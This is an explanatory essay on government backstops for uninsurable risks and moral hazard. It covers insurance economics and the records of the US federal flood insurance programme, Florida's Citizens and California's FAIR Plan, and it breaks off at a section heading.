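# Government backstops for uninsurable risks and their moral hazard record

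## Why private insurers refuse some risks and what governments do about it

A government backstop is a promise by the state to pay losses that private parties will not or cannot cover. Some backstops are explicit, such as the United States statute that guarantees bank deposits up to a fixed sum. Others are implicit, as when people who live beside a river assume that the government will send money after a flood. Governments now provide backstops for losses from floods, storms, wildfires, failed harvests, bank failures, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents. For most of these risks, private insurers either never offered enough cover or withdrew after a disaster, and legislators judged that leaving people without cover would be worse than providing a backstop.

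The usual objection to government backstops is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss. The strength of this objection depends heavily on how a programme is designed. Charging careless customers more, rather than charging everyone the same, gives them a reason to be careful.

### Pooling, and the losses it cannot spread

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) explains why this makes people better off. Most people dislike risk, so they would rather pay the average loss for certain than risk the full loss. If customers' losses are independent, an insurer that collects the average from everyone carries very little risk, because good and bad luck nearly cancel. The premium has to exceed the average loss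 somewhat to cover administration and the cost of capital, but customers will still buy as long as this margin, called the loading, is not too large.

If 10,000 houses each have a 1% chance a year of a fire that costs $200,000, the average annual loss is $2,000 a house, or $20m in all. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only about $2m, so an insurer with a modest reserve can cover its losses in almost any year. If the same houses are instead on a single flood plain, where one year in a hundred a flood does $200,000 of damage to every house, the average loss is still $20m a year. But the insurer pays nothing in a year without a flood and $2bn in a year with one, a hundred times its annual premiums.

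Losses that strike many policyholders at once are correlated, and an insurer cannot eliminate this risk by adding customers. If the losses of any two customers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average claim can never fall below √ρ times that of a single customer's claim, however many people join.

*Charity Hazard*, a survey of the economics of disaster insurance by Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), puts the losses from a big natural catastrophe at 10 to 100 times a year's premiums. An insurer needs capital on that scale to honour its policies, but tax and accounting rules make it hard to accumulate in years without a catastrophe. The insurer must also pay investors a return on capital that sits idle for decades. Premiums therefore rise well above the average loss, and customers drop out.

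Some losses have no clear ceiling. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, far more than any insurance industry could pay. Insurers write limits and exclusions into their policies, which often end cover at about the point where losses become catastrophic.

Some risks are hard to insure because nobody has measured them. Insurers base premiums on probabilities, and Raschky and Weck-Hannemann explain that when a probability is vague, premiums go up and insurers' estimates differ, which makes shopping for cover so tiresome that some people give up. How serious a barrier this is remains open to dispute. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, points out that every new risk starts without loss data, and that this alone is little indication of how well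 insurers will price it later. A risk that keeps changing is a bigger problem, because past losses stop being a guide to future ones.

### When the buyer knows more than the seller

Even small, independent losses can be hard to insure when customers know their own risk better than the insurer does. Suppose three people have expected losses of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 a year, and each would pay up to 20% more than that for cover. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges the average, $2,000. The safest customer, who would pay no more than $1,200, leaves. The average for the other two is $2,500, above the middle customer's limit of $2,400, so that customer leaves too. Only the riskiest customer stays, paying $3,000. All three would have bought cover priced at their own expected loss.

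Adverse selection occurs when the price of insurance does not reflect each buyer's risk, so those with the highest risk buy it and others stay away. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance before the state provided it. Raising the price to match the risk does not work, because each increase drives out the healthiest remaining buyers, and sales may stop at every price. In a 1956 survey that Akerlof cites, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 and 31% of those over 65.

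Competition makes a single blended price even harder to sustain. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) showed this with a model of low-risk and high-risk customers. If everyone holds the same policy at the same price, a rival insurer can offer slightly less cover for a lower premium. Low-risk customers, who seldom claim, switch to the new policy, while high-risk customers keep the fuller cover. The original policy then loses money because it has only high-risk customers paying the blended price.

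Only one pair of policies can last in the model: full cover at a high price for high-risk customers, and partial cover at a low price for the rest, limited enough that high-risk customers prefer the full cover. Low-risk customers end up with less insurance than they would willingly pay for, and high-risk customers are no better off as a result. If there are few high-risk customers, even this pair fails and the market has no equilibrium. But *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2018) found that an equilibrium always exists once firms and customers can choose what information to disclose.

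Rothschild and Stiglitz left floods, plagues and nuclear war out of their model because, they argued, the law of large numbers cannot spread such risks. A flood insurer can face both correlated losses and customers who know better than the insurer which streets flood.

A government can counter adverse selection in a way no private firm can, by making everyone join. Once low-risk customers cannot leave, the scheme can charge everyone the same price. Arrow described this as a transfer from people with a low propensity to suffer losses to people with a high one. This is a cross-subsidy, in which one group pays more than its expected losses so that another can pay less. Arrow observed that in a competitive market, rivals would draw the overcharged customers away. A cross-subsidy lasts only if someone is obliged to fund it, whether compelled policyholders, insurers that owe a levy, or taxpayers.

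Governments can solve the problem of who joins an insurance scheme by making it compulsory, but compulsion does not reduce moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Akerlof noted in passing that moral hazard in the strict sense hurts public and private schemes equally, and a good deal of the trouble with backstops comes from this.

### Whether every gap deserves filling

Arrow thought the case for insurance was so strong that "the government should undertake insurance" wherever a market had failed to emerge. He treated moral hazard as a practical limit. Ideally, customers would have no control over the insured event, but carelessness makes a fire more likely, and a patient with full cover will see the doctor more often. Arrow did not think such limits changed the case for creating many more kinds of insurance.

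Mark Pauly's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* (1968) replied to Arrow that insurance does change how much care people use. Pauly compared insured patients to players in a prisoners' dilemma, where each person's sensible choice leaves the whole group worse off. Every patient may know that excess use raises the premium. But a patient who holds back gives up the whole benefit of the extra care and saves only a small part of its cost, since the other policyholders pay nearly all of it. So nobody holds back, and the premium has to cover everyone's excess use. At that price, some people would rather have no insurance. Pauly concluded that even in an ideal system some risks should go uninsured. Arrow's printed response accepted that complete insurance is no longer the best outcome when cover changes how much people use. The response is reproduced in a short history, also titled *The Economics of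 Moral Hazard*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute.

A risk may be uninsurable because private insurers cannot raise enough capital to survive a bad year, in which case a state that can borrow for decades may be able to cover it. It may also be uninsurable because cover would itself increase losses so much that customers would refuse to pay the full price. A government that insures this second kind of risk can usually keep customers only by charging them less than they cost. The two cases look alike from outside, and both can occur in the same market.

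### Four forms of backstop

Governments that do step in have used four main arrangements.

A residual market is an insurer or pool set up by law to cover customers whom private insurers turn away, such as Florida's Citizens Property Insurance Corporation or California's FAIR Plan. If claims exceed the pool's funds, the law typically allows an assessment, a charge made after the loss on insurers, firms or policyholders, including many who never bought cover from the pool.

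With a direct public insurer, the state writes the policy and carries the risk. Examples are the American flood programme, federal deposit insurance and the monopoly building insurers of the Swiss cantons. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann note that the Swiss insurers can also require owners to protect their buildings.

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. When the state provides it, private companies still sell the policies and deal with the customers, but the state covers part of their losses once a legally defined event occurs or losses reach a legally defined amount. The American terrorism programme works this way, and federal crop insurance comes close. Flood Re in the United Kingdom does the same for household flood cover, although the insurance industry owns it.

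An indemnity with a liability cap protects firms that might cause a disaster. The law limits how much they can owe victims and requires them to carry private insurance up to a certain amount. The state pays some of the losses above that amount, or people expect it to. The Price-Anderson Act does this for nuclear power in the United States. Victims bear any losses that neither the firm nor the state pays.

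A government that sets up none of the four may still provide a backstop through disaster relief. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann cite about half a billion euros of emergency relief in Germany after the 2002 floods, roughly the same in Austria, and almost $60bn that the US Senate voted soon after Hurricane Katrina. They describe such relief as insurance without a premium. People who expect it have less reason to buy a policy or to raise their house above the flood line, and the resulting underinsurance and lower care are called charity hazard. *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (2017) reports that the theoretical case for charity hazard is clear but the evidence is mixed. The effect can occur without a contract, and Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, define moral hazard to include cover that is "explicit or implicit".

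Simply announcing that there will be no relief does not work, because people may not believe it. The economist James Buchanan gave the classic explanation in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted 2025). In the active version of the dilemma, the helper prefers to help whatever the other person does. In the passive version, the helper would rather not have to help, and would not help someone who had prepared, but cannot bear to abandon someone who has not. Either way, the other person can foresee the help and need not prepare. An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics publication, stresses that Buchanan was concerned with the helper's lack of "strategic courage" as much as with the conduct of the people helped. People on a flood plain know that a finance minister who vows to pay nothing will face stranded voters after a flood.

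### When a precaution pays

All of these arguments about care come down to one comparison. An insured person or firm that weighs the money will take a precaution when

(fall in loss probability × amount the insured bears) + premium credit > cost of the precaution.

The premium credit is whatever the insurer takes off the price for customers who have taken the precaution.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost $100m. A safety system costing $0.6m a year would cut the chance to 1%. That would reduce expected losses by $1m a year, so the system is worthwhile for society. But the firm gains from buying it only if its retention, the part of the loss it must bear itself, is more than $60m. With a retention of $70m, the firm's expected saving is $0.7m a year and it buys the system, but with a retention of $30m, the saving is only $0.3m and it does not.

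A premium credit restores the incentive in the second case if it is at least $0.3m, the point at which the firm breaks even. The insurer carries the other $70m, so the system cuts its expected payout by $0.7m a year and it can afford a much larger credit. A fully risk-based premium, which rises and falls with the particular customer's expected losses, would pass all of that saving to the firm. The firm would then gain $1m in total, $0.3m from its own retention and $0.7m from the credit. The retention is therefore the firm's only incentive to take care under a flat price, but its size makes no difference under exact pricing.

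Exact pricing is hard because an insurer can reward a precaution only if it can observe it. Arnott and Stiglitz, in a separate paper on the welfare economics of the problem, trace moral hazard to insurers' inability to monitor perfectly what people do to avoid accidents. A sprinkler, for example, is much easier to inspect than a culture of carefulness. Politics can also interfere with pricing. A rate cap, which is a legal limit on how much a premium may rise each year, keeps the careless customer's premium below its proper level and so shrinks the credit that careful customers receive. Where pricing fails, an insurer or a state can still require the precaution as a condition of cover, as the Swiss cantonal insurers do.

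Insurance, expected relief and a lack of assets can all reduce the loss a firm bears. A firm worth $30m cannot lose more than $30m, however much harm it causes. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and liability does not fully deter it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats expected relief and limited assets as distortions that exist before anyone buys a policy, and concludes that insurance can make a firm safer if the premium follows the risk. If the owner of the plant in the earlier example has $30m of assets and no insurance, the safety system's expected saving is only $0.3m, so the owner does not install it. If the owner must insure the $70m they could never pay, at a fully risk-based premium, the system earns a premium credit of $0.7m and the owner installs it.

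The condition is an imperfect forecast because it assumes that the insured counts a dollar of expected loss as a dollar. That is a fair approximation for large firms, but households dislike risk and may take more care than the condition predicts. Households also misjudge rare disasters. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann describe the common conviction that "it won't happen to me", and a family that believes this will ignore a precaution at almost any retention. The condition still shows whether each feature of a programme pushes towards more or less care.

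It also gives a way to judge a backstop by its record. Who joins, and can the safest customers leave? When claims exceed premiums, do policyholders, insurers, or taxpayers who never chose the risk pay the difference? Does the price follow the risk closely enough to reward precautions? Nearly every programme starts out cheap for some customers, so what happened when someone tried to raise the price?

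## Federal flood insurance in the United States

Most American homeowners' policies exclude floods. By the 1950s it was clear that private companies could not sell flood cover at a profit, and Congress began to consider federal flood insurance. The Government Accountability Office's *Flood Insurance* (2023) gives two reasons for the private market's failure. Insurers knew too little about flood risk to set accurate premiums, and catastrophic floods would have pushed premiums beyond what many households could pay. In 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, largely to slow the rising cost of federal aid to flooded towns.

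The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the programme and carries the risk. Most customers never deal with FEMA, because private insurers sell the policies under their own names and handle the claims. FEMA pays the insurers about 30% of the premium for this work, and they bear none of the losses. Cover for a family house is limited to $250,000 for the building and $100,000 for its contents.

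### Cover in return for building rules

FEMA may sell flood insurance only in communities that adopt its flood maps and regulate building on the floodplain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025), a community must, at a minimum, require permits for development in the "special flood hazard area", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. Every new house there must have its lowest floor at or above the height that a flood with a 1% annual chance would reach. Joining is voluntary, but residents of communities that stay out cannot buy federal flood insurance and have difficulty getting other federal help on the mapped floodplain. More than 22,000 communities have joined.

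Setting building standards for new houses in floodplains was a sensible way to limit moral hazard, since building a house higher costs far less than raising it later. FEMA credits the standards with preventing almost $2.4bn of flood losses a year.

Local governments enforce the rules but don't pay the claims. Two reviews that FEMA commissioned estimated that 70% to 85% of communities complied with the standards and that only 58% to 70% of buildings fully met them. FEMA can put a town on probation or suspend it for lax enforcement, but it cannot remove a town for running up large claims.

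Since 1973 the law has required owners in flood hazard areas to buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. This keeps some low-risk customers in the programme who might otherwise leave, but only in areas that FEMA has mapped as hazardous.

### Old houses, new maps and repeated floods

The building rules did not protect houses that already stood on the floodplain. Congress told FEMA to charge premiums below the expected losses on these houses. The discount applied to buildings that dated from before the community's first flood map or before the end of 1974, whichever was later. Congress reasoned that owners who paid something towards their own recovery would need less disaster relief. About 15% of policies still carried this discount in October 2023.

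Another 15% or so had "grandfathered" rates. When a new FEMA map put a house in a riskier zone, an owner who had kept up their coverage could keep paying the old zone's rate. FEMA tries to recover the lost revenue from other policyholders on the floodplain, so it does not call this a subsidy. It is still a cross-subsidy, and the Congressional Research Service notes that nobody is sure whether the extra charges match the discounts.

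The programme's most expensive customers are the owners of houses that flood repeatedly. *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley 2026), a GAO director's statement to Congress, reports that in January 2026 FEMA insured 112,640 "repetitive loss" properties that had not yet been raised, moved, floodproofed or demolished. They made up about 2.5% of policies. By December 2021, properties with two or more losses had received 48% of all the claims money the programme had ever paid. This second group is larger because it includes houses that no longer exist or have left the programme, so the figures do not show that 2.5% of customers account for half of claims.

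The number of repetitive loss properties is growing faster than FEMA can deal with them. Including uninsured properties, it rose from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026. Between 1989 and 2025, FEMA grants paid to protect or remove only 12,972 such properties. From 2008 to 2014, buying and demolishing a house cost the federal government $136,000 on average, and raising one cost $107,000. Purchases typically take two or three years or longer, by which time many owners have repaired the house and decided not to sell. Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024, and by February 2026 FEMA had approved 82 purchases in North Carolina, with more than 575 applications waiting.

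If a flood substantially damages a building, local rules can require the owner to rebuild to current standards. The flood insurance policy pays up to $30,000 towards the cost, but raising a house costs $107,000 on average. Many repeat floods do too little damage each time to trigger the rule, and not every community counts them together, so the programme can keep paying to restore the same ground floor.

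### The debt

The programme was not designed to hold enough money for an extreme year, so the 1968 Act lets FEMA borrow from the Treasury and repay the loan from later premiums. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026), the year-end debt never exceeded about $920m between 1980 and 2004 and returned to zero several times, with some help from Congress in the early 1980s.

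After Hurricane Katrina, FEMA borrowed $16.6bn in fiscal year 2006, nearly four times what it had borrowed in the previous 26 years combined. It borrowed another $6.25bn in 2013 after Hurricane Sandy. By September 2017 the debt had reached the legal limit of $30.425bn, and claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria were still arriving. In October 2017 Congress cancelled $16bn of the debt so that FEMA could pay those claims, and FEMA borrowed another $6.1bn two weeks later. GAO counted $36.5bn of borrowing between 2005 and 2023. A further $2bn loan in February 2025 left FEMA owing $22.525bn.

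Since 2005, policyholders have repaid $2.82bn of principal and paid $6.17bn in interest on the programme's debt. Interest now costs about $619m a year, roughly 13% of the $4.6bn that the programme collects. The annual interest bill almost doubled when FEMA had to refinance $6.6bn of loans at 4.75%, up from 0.125%. Current policyholders are therefore paying for floods that struck other people up to twenty years ago, which GAO points out is contrary to actuarial principles.

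Taxpayers paid the $16bn and will probably pay much of the rest. GAO calculated that repaying the debt (then $20.5bn) over 30 years at 2.5% interest would take about $1.9bn a year, equivalent to a 60% surcharge on every policy in the first year. Some customers would leave, so fewer would remain to repay the debt.

Another bad year would add to the programme's debt. In September 2025 it had $1.7bn in its two funds and could borrow another $7.9bn. A storm on the scale of Katrina would cost it about $21.2bn in today's money, and FEMA estimates the chance of one that large at 1% to 2% a year. The programme buys some private reinsurance, and a $1.042bn policy paid out in full after Harvey. But the 2025 cover was worth only $757.8m and applied only if a single storm cost more than $7bn.

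Some federal flood insurance debt was inevitable after Katrina because the program covers correlated losses. But premiums in the quiet years afterwards were too low to pay it back, which GAO blames mainly on the discounts that Congress required.

### Congress raises the price and then relents

In July 2012 Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act, which aimed to end most of the discounts. Under its harshest provision, anyone who bought a main home with subsidised insurance after 6 July 2012 had to pay the full premium at once. Buyers facing much higher premiums will offer less for a house, so owners could lose money years before their own premiums rose.

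When a new flood map came out, discounted and grandfathered premiums in the area were to rise to the full price over five years. Second homes, businesses and properties with severe repeated losses faced rises of 25% a year straight away.

The Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act of 2014 reversed most of the provisions of the 2012 Biggert-Waters Act that affected people's main homes, less than two years after they became law.

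| Property | After the 2012 Act | After the 2014 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised main home, bought after July 2012 | Full price at once | Subsidy back, then rises of 5–15% a year |
| Subsidised main home, uninsured in July 2012 | Full price at once | Subsidy back, then rises of 5–15% a year |
| Other subsidised main homes | Full price within five years of a new map | Rises of 5–15% a year |
| Grandfathered homes | Full price within five years of a new map | Grandfathering back |
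| Second homes and businesses | Rises of 25% a year | No change |
| Severe repeated losses | Rises of 25% a year | No change |

The 2014 Act also limited the annual rise for most individual policies to 18% and created a discount for houses that a revised map places in the hazard area for the first time. To recover some of the lost revenue, Congress added a flat annual surcharge to every policy, $25 for a main home and $250 for anything else. The surcharge also applies to customers who already pay full price, so they help fund other people's discounts.

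Congress kept the 25% premium increases for second homes and businesses. It seems to have been willing to charge the full price to almost everyone except families in their main homes, who are the programme's typical customers.

### How Risk Rating 2.0 prices a house

FEMA made the next attempt by changing how it calculated premiums within the caps that Congress had set. The old method, which dated from the 1970s, based premiums mainly on the flood zone and the house's height relative to the expected flood, and it applied the same rates nationwide. Two houses in one zone could have the same premium even if one stood beside the river and the other at the far edge of the floodplain. The method accounted for flooding from rivers and the sea but not from heavy rain.

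Risk Rating 2.0 applied to new customers from October 2021 and to existing customers as they renewed from April 2022. It calculates premiums from the national level down to the individual house.

FEMA sorted American single-family homes into groups of similar homes. It estimated their average annual losses with several catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible floods, then checked the results against its claims from 1992 to mid-2018 and adjusted them. It added the costs of selling policies and settling claims, the net cost of reinsurance and a margin for the risk it keeps. The total is what the whole programme needs to collect.

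FEMA then divides that total among individual houses, using factors that include distance to water, elevation, type of foundation, height of the first floor, number of storeys, whether machinery such as a boiler sits low down, and the cost of rebuilding, which the old method ignored. GAO explains that rebuilding cost matters because a $5m house is far more likely than a $250,000 house to claim the full $250,000 of coverage. That much damage destroys the $250,000 house completely, which takes a rare and severe flood, but it is only 5% of the value of the $5m house, which a much milder flood can cause. Both owners used to pay the same for this coverage, so owners of modest homes were overpaying to cover expensive ones.

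About 19% of policyholders saw their premium fall at once, which had never happened under the old method. Premiums for most of the others have to rise, and for 9% of policies the eventual increase exceeds 300%. The median premium in December 2022 was $689 a year, and GAO estimated that the median at full price would be $1,288. Many of the most underpriced policies were on the Gulf Coast, where the flood risk is among the highest in the country. Ten states sued FEMA in June 2023, arguing among other things that the new rates broke the requirement to offer insurance at reasonable prices.

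Some of what customers pay still has little to do with risk. Under the Community Rating System, FEMA takes 5% to 45% off premiums in towns that do more than the minimum, and other policyholders in the same state pay for most of the discount. Of the nineteen activities that earn the discount, GAO found that only four, including maintaining drains and protecting buildings, reduce flood damage to the houses FEMA currently insures. Others, such as outreach projects and better maps, may well be worthwhile, but owners get the discount whether or not their own houses are safer. FEMA expects to begin replacing the system by December 2027.

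### What the rate cap costs

GAO gives the example of a main home whose annual premium was $1,017 before the change and would be $2,200 at full price. The 18% cap limits the first-year premium to $1,200. The owner also pays $288 in charges, made up of a reserve fund assessment of 18% of the premium ($216), the $25 surcharge and a $47 fee, for a total of $1,488.

If the full price stays at $2,200, the premium rises to $1,416, $1,671 and $1,972, and reaches the full price in the fifth year. Over the first four years the owner pays about $2,540 less than the risk costs. GAO estimated that such gaps across the programme came to $2.7bn in 2023 and would total about $27bn by 2037, when it expected 95% of policies to have reached their full price. The shortfall doesn't appear in the federal budget until a hurricane arrives and FEMA has to borrow.

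The cap also weakens the reward for precautions. Suppose the owner in GAO's example could raise the house and cut the full price of coverage from $2,200 to $1,400. The premium in the first year would be $1,200 either way, so the owner would save nothing. The saving would be $16 in the second year, $271 in the third, $572 in the fourth and the full $800 only in the fifth. A family that expects to move within a few years would get little of this directly, although a buyer might pay more for the house. The wait is longer where the gap between the old premium and the full price is wider, and the houses with wider gaps tend to be those that would benefit most from being raised.

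A separate surcharge now applies to owners who claim repeatedly. Cackley's example is a South Carolina house that costs $1,507 a year to insure and has had one flood claim since April 2023. A second claim would add $482 to the next renewal, and a third would raise the surcharge to $964. Losses before April 2023 don't count, even for a house that flooded five times in the 1990s.

GAO would replace the cap with direct help for households that cannot afford the full price, funded openly in the budget. The cap gives a discount to a rich owner of an underpriced beach house but nothing to a poor family already paying full price. The argument for the cap is that without it many people would cancel their policies and rely on federal relief after the next flood. GAO agrees that this is a real danger, so its proposal pairs higher prices with means-tested help. FEMA has no authority to run such a program,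 and by February 2026 Congress had not acted on the idea.

### Who buys, and who has stopped

GAO's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) reports that the number of federal policies fell from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026, and that growth in private coverage offset the decline. Private insurers wrote 14% of all flood policies in 2025. The Associated Press found that federal policies had fallen by about 500,000 in five years and named price increases as a big factor (*Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it*, ABC News, 2026). The timing fits, since Risk Rating 2.0 began five years ago, but policies had already been falling for a decade, so price cannot be the whole explanation.

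Most people at risk never bought federal flood insurance, even at subsidised prices. In April 2026, 86% of high-risk properties had no federal policy. The main reason people have one is that federal rules require flood insurance for most mortgages in the hazard area on FEMA's maps. An estimated 43% of properties in that area have flood insurance, compared with 2% outside it. GAO estimates that about 13 million high-risk properties lie outside the area, mainly because FEMA's maps leave out floods from heavy rain.

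Lenders do not always enforce the requirement that certain mortgaged properties carry flood insurance. In New York City, researchers estimated that 61% of the mortgaged properties that needed cover had it in 2012, the year of Hurricane Sandy, and 73% had it by 2016. Among properties in the hazard area without a mortgage, the figure was 37%, about the same as outside the area.

Some people go without flood insurance because they expect the government to cover their losses, but federal disaster aid is much smaller on average than an insurance payout. GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* says that over the past decade FEMA's disaster aid has averaged $3,500 per homeowner, while the average flood insurance claim paid $88,700. Other uninsured people think their ordinary home policy covers floods, or assume a "100-year flood" will not happen to them,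 although the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 26%.

### Does cover make householders careless?

*Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (2017), by Paul Hudson and colleagues, tested whether people with insurance did less to reduce their risk than people without it. The researchers applied four statistical models to household surveys from Germany and the United States, covering two natural hazards. They found no moral hazard in either country, but did find signs of possible adverse selection.

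Insurance may still make some people less careful. The surveys compare people who have insurance with people who don't, and the two groups differ in other ways. If cautious people both buy insurance and protect their homes, their caution could hide a small amount of carelessness that the insurance causes. But the result is strong evidence against the simple idea that families buy a policy and stop worrying about floods.

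In *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (2022), Katherine Wagner used differences in premiums between houses to estimate how price affects demand for federal flood insurance and the cost of claims. Fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones bought cover, although premiums were only about two-thirds of their expected losses. A risk-averse homeowner who understood the odds would buy at that price. Wagner found that buyers and non-buyers differed in how well their houses could withstand a flood, which an insurer can observe and charge for, but found no sign that they were acting on private knowledge of their risk. This selection problem is milder than the one in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, where the insurer cannot tell customers apart, and better pricing can largely solve it.

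There are good reasons to expect little moral hazard among householders. The policy leaves them with a lot to lose. It pays nothing for a hotel while builders repair the house, covers basements only in part and stops at $250,000. One insured family in the Associated Press report, from Letcher, Kentucky, got enough from its policy to pay off the mortgage after the 2022 flood, but still spent about three months in a friend's basement and lost much of what it owned. Many families also think a flood so unlikely that they would take no precautions even without insurance. The building code has often set the height of the floor, the most important precaution, before the family moves in.

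In *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, Abigail Peralta and Jonathan Scott compared counties that gained access to the programme at different times and found that access increased the population of flood-prone counties. Surveys of household precautions would miss this effect, because a family that takes careful precautions may still live on a floodplain because cover there is cheap. For most of the programme's history, many of the extra residents paid premiums that did not match their risk.

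### The position in late 2026

In May 2026 the FEMA Review Council, which the president set up in January 2025 to consider the agency's future, proposed moving flood policies to private insurers. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) describes the proposed voluntary "take-out" programme, in which private companies would take over policies from FEMA. The Council also suggested an online marketplace where a customer would have to choose a private policy if it cost no more than 10% above the full Risk Rating 2.0 price.

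Private insurers will want only the profitable policies. FEMA cannot refuse a customer because of risk, so it would keep the houses that flood most and lose the premiums from those that seldom do. It would still owe $22.5bn, with fewer customers' premiums to cover the interest. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members would take over the policies, told a Senate committee in 2025 that the private market "just wouldn't be able to do it" at close to current prices.

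The building rules would also weaken, because towns adopt them to get federal cover, and a fee on each federal policy helps pay for maps and floodplain management. The Council did not propose a replacement for that money. Several public comments pointed out that it also made no recommendations on premium increases or on how to get more homes insured.

GAO's October 2026 recommendations aim instead to insure more people. GAO wants Congress to count every source of flooding, including heavy rain, when deciding who must buy cover, and to publish the flood risk of each property. Lenders would have to give borrowers a flood insurance quote with any federally backed mortgage, and the $250,000 coverage limit, about half the median price of a home, would rise. All four changes need legislation. GAO also proposed six legislative changes in 2023, and Congress had enacted none of them by February 2026.

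House bill H.R. 5484 would keep the programme running for five years, pay for more flood protection and cap annual premium increases. A cap below 18% would mean premiums take longer to reach full price, adding to the shortfall.

Congress has extended the programme only a few months at a time since its last long-term authorisation ended in September 2017. Hemenway (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, counts 36 of these short-term extensions. The authority lapsed for 43 days during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. FEMA could not sell or renew policies, and the amount it could borrow for claims fell from more than $30bn to $1bn. The authority lapsed again for two days in February 2026. *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* (Simpson, 2026) cites a National Association of Realtors estimate that a lapse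 can disrupt around 1,300 property sales a day. The current extension, which Congress passed in September, expires at the end of 11 December 2026.

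## Florida's Citizens and California's FAIR Plan

Standard American home policies cover wind and fire, so private insurers bear most of the losses from hurricanes and wildfires. State governments regulate what those insurers charge. Mortgage lenders require this coverage, so an owner whom every insurer refuses may struggle to refinance or sell. Many states have set up a residual market for such owners. Florida's is Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, a state body, and California's is the FAIR Plan (Fair Access to Insurance Requirements), a pool of private insurers. Citizens has twice grown past 1.4 million policies and then shrunk, and the FAIR Plan nearly tripled in size between 2021 and 2026.

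### How an insurer of last resort is meant to stay small

The simplest safeguard is to admit only people whom private insurers have refused. Californians must make a "diligent search" of the private market before applying to the FAIR Plan, and Florida turns away applicants who have a private offer close to Citizens' price.

Price matters at least as much, because customers will leave a pool that charges more than private insurers whenever they can. Limited coverage has a similar effect. The FAIR Plan sells little more than fire insurance, so its customers have to buy a second policy for risks such as theft and water damage.

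The pool needs the power to levy assessments because it insures houses that other insurers rejected. These houses are often close together, so one fire or storm can hit many of them at once.

Assessments give private insurers only a weak incentive to keep the pool small, even though the insurers pay for its losses. Suppose ten insurers each have a tenth of the market, and a house on a wooded ridge has expected claims $1,000 a year higher than the premium they are allowed to charge. An insurer that refuses the house saves $1,000. If the pool takes the house at the same price, it eventually assesses the insurers for the shortfall, and the one that refused pays only $100. All ten therefore refuse such houses and share the losses. Pauly described the same problem among insured patients, who each used too much care because others shared the cost.

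### Florida freezes the price

The Florida legislature created Citizens in 2002 by merging two older pools, one for windstorm cover on the coast and one for ordinary home policies. As a government body, Citizens pays no federal income tax, so it can save premiums in years with few storms more easily than a private insurer.

Citizens had little time to save before four hurricanes hit Florida within about six weeks in 2004, leaving it with a deficit of roughly $500m. It charged the state's property insurers nearly 7% of their premiums, and the insurers passed the charge on to their customers. The 2005 storms, above all Hurricane Wilma, produced a second deficit of about $1.8bn. The legislature paid $715m of that from taxes. Most of the rest came from a charge of 1.4%, later 1%, on property policies throughout the state. This charge lasted from 2007 to 2015, so it also fell on people who bought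 their first homes long after Wilma.

Until 2007, Florida deliberately kept Citizens expensive by requiring its rates to be at least as high as those of the most expensive large private insurer in the area. But private premiums rose steeply after 2005, and in January 2007 the legislature cancelled a planned Citizens rate increase, froze its rates and dropped that requirement. That year it also let homeowners with a private offer join Citizens if the offer was more than 15% above Citizens' price.

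The freeze lasted until the end of 2009, when it was replaced by a cap that limited each policyholder's rate increases to 10% a year, much as Congress limits increases in federal flood premiums. If Citizens starts out 10% more expensive than a private insurer, as a last resort should, and private prices then rise by 20% a year while Citizens' price rises by 10%, Citizens will be cheaper after two years.

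| | Private price | Citizens' price | Private offer compared with Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3,000 | $3,300 | 9% cheaper |
| After 1 year | $3,600 | $3,630 | 1% cheaper |
| After 2 years | $4,320 | $3,993 | 8% dearer |
| After 3 years | $5,184 | $4,392 | 18% dearer |
| After 4 years | $6,221 | $4,832 | 29% dearer |

By the third year the owner qualifies for Citizens under the 15% test, even though a private insurer is willing to cover the house. Citizens is meant to be a last resort, but here it takes a customer from a private insurer that, unlike Citizens, has to cover its costs. If a big storm leaves Citizens short of money, neighbours who stayed with private insurers help pay through the assessment.

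Citizens grew to about 1.5 million policies by 2012. Its market share had reached 23% in 2011, according to Insurance Journal's *Sign of the Times* (2026). By luck, no hurricane made landfall in Florida between Wilma and 2016, so Citizens built up reserves and private insurers were glad to take over its policies. By 2019 it had about 420,000 left. The underpriced policies of those years never produced the deficit they could have, so their record understates the freeze's risk.

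### The second surge, and how Florida reversed it

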